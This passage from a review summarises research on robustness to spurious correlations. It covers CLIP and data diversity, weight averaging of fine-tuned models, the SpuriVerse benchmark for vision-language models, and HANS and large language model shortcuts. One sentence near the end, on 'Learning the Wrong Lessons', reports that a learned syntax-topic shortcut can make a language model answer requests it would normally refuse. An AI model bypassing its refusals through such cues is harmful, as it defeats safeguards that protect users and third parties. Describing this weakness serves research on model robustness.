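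In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible explanations for CLIP's robustness. Earlier work had largely ruled out one of them, the amount of data, because models trained on less of the same data stay on the same line.

To find out whether captions help, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one set of models on the photographs with this text, as in CLIP, and another with ordinary class labels instead. Both sets of models followed roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP.

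They also ran the opposite test on YFCC-15M, about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP training does give effective robustness. They pretrained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose text mentioned exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% across the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP training on all the images and captions. Its effective robustness was similar, although it had no language model.

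Changing the wording of the test captions sometimes raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as random guessing does. The remaining possible explanation for CLIP's robustness was its contrastive loss, which trains the model to tell matching image-caption pairs from mismatched ones. But networks trained on ImageNet with related losses had little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the make-up of its training data, which is more diverse than ImageNet. They reach this conclusion mainly by ruling out other explanations, and they do not identify which kind of diversity matters. Their YFCC models are half as accurate on ImageNet as the best CLIP models, so the explanation might not hold at higher accuracy. A later study, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023), still calls the cause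 an open question.

Pretraining can also affect how easily a classifier can use the core feature. *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues, 2024) compared two pretrained networks on Waterbirds by training linear classifiers on their features with 512 examples. Classifiers trained on ResNet-50 features identified the kind of bird 85% of the time and the background 81% of the time. With features from DINOv2, which was pretrained on a large collection of unlabeled images, the figures were 95% and 65%. When the core feature is strong, a classifier gains little accuracy by also using the background, as in the two-feature model.

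That advantage depends on the shortcut. When Harutyunyan and colleagues added a perfect indicator of the background to the DINOv2 features, standard training again gave no robustness to that shortcut.

### Backgrounds that mislead CLIP

Zero-shot CLIP is less accurate on waterbirds pictured on land, even though it was not trained on the Waterbirds training set. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP correctly labelled 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land. The 70.1% is well below the 92.9% worst-group accuracy of a much smaller ResNet-50 after last-layer retraining.

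Most tests of spurious features target the shortcuts of ImageNet classifiers, which CLIP may not share. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) therefore built a dataset, CounterAnimal, around CLIP's own failures. They collected wildlife photographs from the website iNaturalist, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then tested one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32, and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each of the 45 remaining animals, the "easy" group contains photographs with the background where accuracy was highest, and the "hard" group contains those with the background where it was lowest. The ViT-B/32 recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass.

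Other CLIP models also did worse on the hard group. The table shows seven of the 21 that Wang and colleagues tested. LAION is a public collection of captioned web images, and DataComp is a more carefully filtered one.

| Model, from smaller to larger | Training data (image–caption pairs) | Easy | Hard | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
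| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp, 1 billion | 80.4% | 64.2% | 16.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 400 million | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |

Larger models did better on both groups. Training on five times as much LAION data added only one point on the hard group for the ViT-B/16 and three for the ViT-L/14. Filtering the data helped much more. The ViT-L/14 trained on the filtered DataComp set beat the far larger ViT-bigG/14 on both groups, with half as many training pairs.

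Across all 21 models, accuracy on the easy and hard groups had a correlation of 0.98. So even on a test designed to expose CLIP's shortcuts, the CLIP models that did better on usual backgrounds also did better on unusual ones.

Wang and colleagues also report that ImageNet classifiers are more robust than CLIP on these photographs. An ImageNet ViT-B/16 scored 85.0% on the easy group and 75.0% on the hard one, while OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 85.4% and 70.3%. This reverses the usual ranking, but the comparison favours the ImageNet classifiers because Wang and colleagues chose backgrounds on which a CLIP model was less accurate. That CLIP model has the largest drop, 30 points, as expected. Tests built from an ImageNet classifier's mistakes, such as ImageNet-A, can have the opposite bias.

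Their theory and a further experiment support Fang and colleagues' conclusion that CLIP's training objective is not what makes it robust. They prove that, for a model with one core and one spurious feature, CLIP training matches captions to backgrounds if the two correlate strongly enough. They then fine-tuned CLIP on images whose background colour usually matched the object. Fine-tuning with the CLIP objective gave no meaningful gain in robustness over ordinary training, even when the captions named the colour.

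*From What to How* (2025) supports the finding on size with a different test, which includes 50 of the spurious features that Neuhaus and colleagues found in ImageNet. Larger CLIP models were consistently better at telling real members of a class from images showing only the spurious feature. CLIP also did better than linear classifiers on these images, but worse on ambiguous class names such as "crane" and on images containing written words.

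Newer pretrained models do not always do better. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) tested several pretrained models without further training. On one benchmark, CLIP did worse than a classifier trained on the task in the ordinary way (ERM). On another, with four dog breeds and six backgrounds, CLIP did best of the pretrained models, ahead of the much newer Qwen3-VL-Thinking.

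### Averaging the weights of two models

Developers usually fine-tune a model like CLIP on their own task, which can make it more accurate on that task but less robust. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet, its ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, but its average accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet fell from 73.4% to 68.6%.

The change in accuracy differed between the shifts that make up the average. Accuracy rose by six points on ImageNetV2, which closely copies ImageNet, but fell by 12 points on ImageNet-A and by nine on artistic renditions.

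Ordinary changes to the training settings also produced an inverse trend. With a smaller CLIP model, increasing the learning rate from very low to moderate raised accuracy by five points on ImageNet but lowered it by eight on the shifted sets. Other settings differed by at most 0.3 points on ImageNet but by up to eight points on the shifted sets. These results, which come from standard fine-tuning rather than deliberately diversified models, support Teney and colleagues' warning against choosing models by ID accuracy alone.

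Wortsman and colleagues' remedy is to average the two models' weights. If θ₀ stands for all the weights of the zero-shot model and θ₁ for those of the fine-tuned model, the new model has the weights:

- (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

With α = 0.5, a weight that is 2 in the zero-shot model and 3 in the fine-tuned one becomes 2.5. The new model is no larger or slower than the original.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of the five shifts | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | Renditions | Sketches |
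|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% | 70.5% | 77.7% | 69.1% | 89.0% | 60.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% | 76.8% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 79.8% | 57.9% |
| Averaged, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% | 79.5% | 79.9% | 71.1% | 89.4% | 64.7% |

The averaged model beats both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models on all six test sets, so the conflict between those two was not a trade-off at the frontier. A small trade-off may remain among the averaged models, because the best α depends on the test set. But choosing α for ImageNet alone would add only 0.3 points there, and choosing it for the shifted sets would add only 0.5 points to their average.

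When fine-tuning changes only the final layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores, so the method works like the ensembles described earlier. The zero-shot model tends to be more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model on ordinary ones, so the more accurate model usually determines the combined prediction.

This explanation covers only the final layer. Averaging all the weights of two networks trained separately from scratch gives a useless network. Wortsman and colleagues suggest that averaging works here because the fine-tuned model started from the zero-shot one, so the weights between the two also give accurate models.

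They report gains on six further shifts, including satellite images and wildlife camera photos. With α = 0.5, accuracy on the shifted data was 1.7 to 23.2 points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy on the reference data fell by at most 0.3 points. None of these tests isolates a single spurious feature, so they don't show whether the averaged model relies less on particular shortcuts.

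### Questions that mislead vision-language models

More recent vision-language models answer questions about images. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces SpuriVerse, a benchmark that tests these models' reliance on shortcuts. One example pairs an image of someone holding an umbrella in visible sunshine with a question about the weather. A model that associates umbrellas with rain may give the wrong answer.

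Yang and colleagues started with the mistakes of one strong model and narrowed them down:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks, and it got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to spurious features, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases.
3. For each case, they generated ten images with the spurious feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer.
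4. They kept the 124 cases where the feature lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max by at least 30 points.

They tested 15 models on the original questions, on the generated images with the spurious feature, and on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Original misleading questions | Generated misleading images | Ordinary questions |
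|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 21.0% | 24.6% | 64.0% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models did worse than random guessing on the original misleading questions. But Yang and colleagues selected these questions because they mislead models, and the 124 cases come from about 1% of GPT-4o's errors, so the scores don't measure how often shortcuts cause mistakes in general. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't describe current systems.

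Comparing the models with each other is more informative. On the generated images, models that did better on ordinary questions also tended to do better on misleading ones, with a correlation of 0.79 across the 15 models. On the original questions the correlation was only 0.17, probably partly because GPT-4o did well on ordinary questions but tied for the lowest score on a set chosen from its own mistakes. Neither correlation suggests that more accurate models rely more on shortcuts.

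### What fine-tuning on misleading questions costs

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the smaller models and tested them on kinds of spurious correlation held out of training.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Original misleading questions | Generated misleading images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | Nothing | 41.6% | 39.2% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Original misleading questions | 59.2% | 60.5% | 66.5% |
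| Llama 3.2 11B | Generated misleading images | 80.0% | 79.1% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Generated and ordinary | 71.2% | 68.9% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Nothing | 35.2% | 41.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Original misleading questions | 45.6% | 45.1% | 81.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Generated misleading images | 78.4% | 75.6% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Generated and ordinary | 64.8% | 64.6% | 74.5% |

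Training on the generated images roughly doubled accuracy on the original misleading questions, but lowered accuracy on ordinary ones by 17 points for Llama and 14 for Qwen. Yang and colleagues also varied the share of misleading examples in the training data from 0% to 100%. As the share grew, accuracy on misleading questions rose and accuracy on ordinary questions fell.

By these figures, fine-tuning on the generated images raises Llama's overall accuracy only if misleading questions make up more than about 30% of all questions. For Qwen, the threshold is about 24%.

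Yang and colleagues suggest that the models need shortcuts for their high accuracy on ordinary questions. But the fine-tuning may have taught the models a new shortcut instead. In every misleading example, the answer that the scene most strongly suggests is wrong, so a model can do well by learning to reject the obvious answer, even for kinds of scene it has not seen before. It would then do badly on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right.

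Two other results are evidence against an unavoidable trade-off. Qwen's accuracy on the original misleading questions rose ten points after training on other misleading questions, with no loss on ordinary ones, although the test had only about 25 misleading questions. When Yang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to look for spurious features and describe them before answering, its accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on the original misleading questions and from 43% to 58% on the generated images. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only two points.

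### Language models and rare counterexamples

Tests on text show more clearly how pretraining helps. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) examines models that decide whether one sentence implies another. In their training data, MultiNLI, when two sentences share most of their words, the first usually implies the second. Many pairs in the HANS test break this pattern. For example, "The judge who thanked the lawyer left" does not imply "The lawyer left".

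| Model | MultiNLI (ID) | HANS (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, not pretrained | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% |

RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was trained on ten times as much text. Pretraining on more text and using a larger model each raised accuracy on both test sets.

Tu and colleagues found that this improvement depends on a few counterexamples in the fine-tuning data. In 727 of MultiNLI's 393,000 pairs, the first sentence contains every word of the second but does not imply it. The researchers removed the pairs that most strongly contradicted the shortcut, ranked by how many words the two sentences shared. After they removed 6.4% of the data, most pretrained models did little better than chance on HANS, like models without pretraining. Removing the same number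 of pairs at random did no harm.

Pretraining therefore helped the models learn from rare counterexamples, but they still needed those examples and enough training time to learn from them. Accuracy on MultiNLI stopped improving after about three epochs, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stopped training when ID accuracy levelled off would have missed much of the improvement on HANS.

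On a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, pretraining raised ID accuracy from 83% to about 91% but brought little or no gain on misleading pairs, in which the questions differ only in word order. The training data contains just 247 similar counterexamples. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 misleading pairs, accuracy rose slowly to around 90%, while on HANS it quickly reached 100%. The number of counterexamples a model needs evidently depends on how hard the core feature is to learn.

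### Shortcuts in large language models

BERT and RoBERTa are tiny by current standards, and studies of newer models seldom compare stronger with weaker ones. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) did so in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, fine-tuning Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They planted an irrelevant pattern in 10% or 90% of the training examples. In one dataset, the correct answers in the affected examples contained a date that the question did not require. In another, the affected maths problems all had answers between 1 and 5.

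Planting the pattern in more examples lowered accuracy on some tasks, such as answering questions about a passage when the training answers were all "no answer". It made little difference on the maths tasks, where accuracy sometimes rose slightly. Shuieh and colleagues write that larger models may be more robust overall but call this inconclusive, and on one task the smaller models did slightly better. The experiment measures accuracy only on broader data than the models trained on, so it can't show whether improving accuracy on the training distribution lowers it elsewhere.

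*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) identifies a shortcut that language models learn without anyone planting it. They associate certain sentence structures with certain topics, and their accuracy drops when a familiar structure appears with a different topic. The same weakness can make a model answer requests that it would normally refuse. The paper calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because the researchers couldn't confirm that these models had trained on the dataset containing the correlation. The paper did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

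Uncertainty about the training data also makes ordinary benchmark scores harder to interpret. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier evidence that language models score higher on public maths benchmarks than on equivalent new questions. The gap was larger for models more likely to reproduce the benchmark's examples, which suggests that these models had memorised some of the examples. A model can therefore score lower on new questions from the same distribution, even without a distribution shift or a spurious feature.
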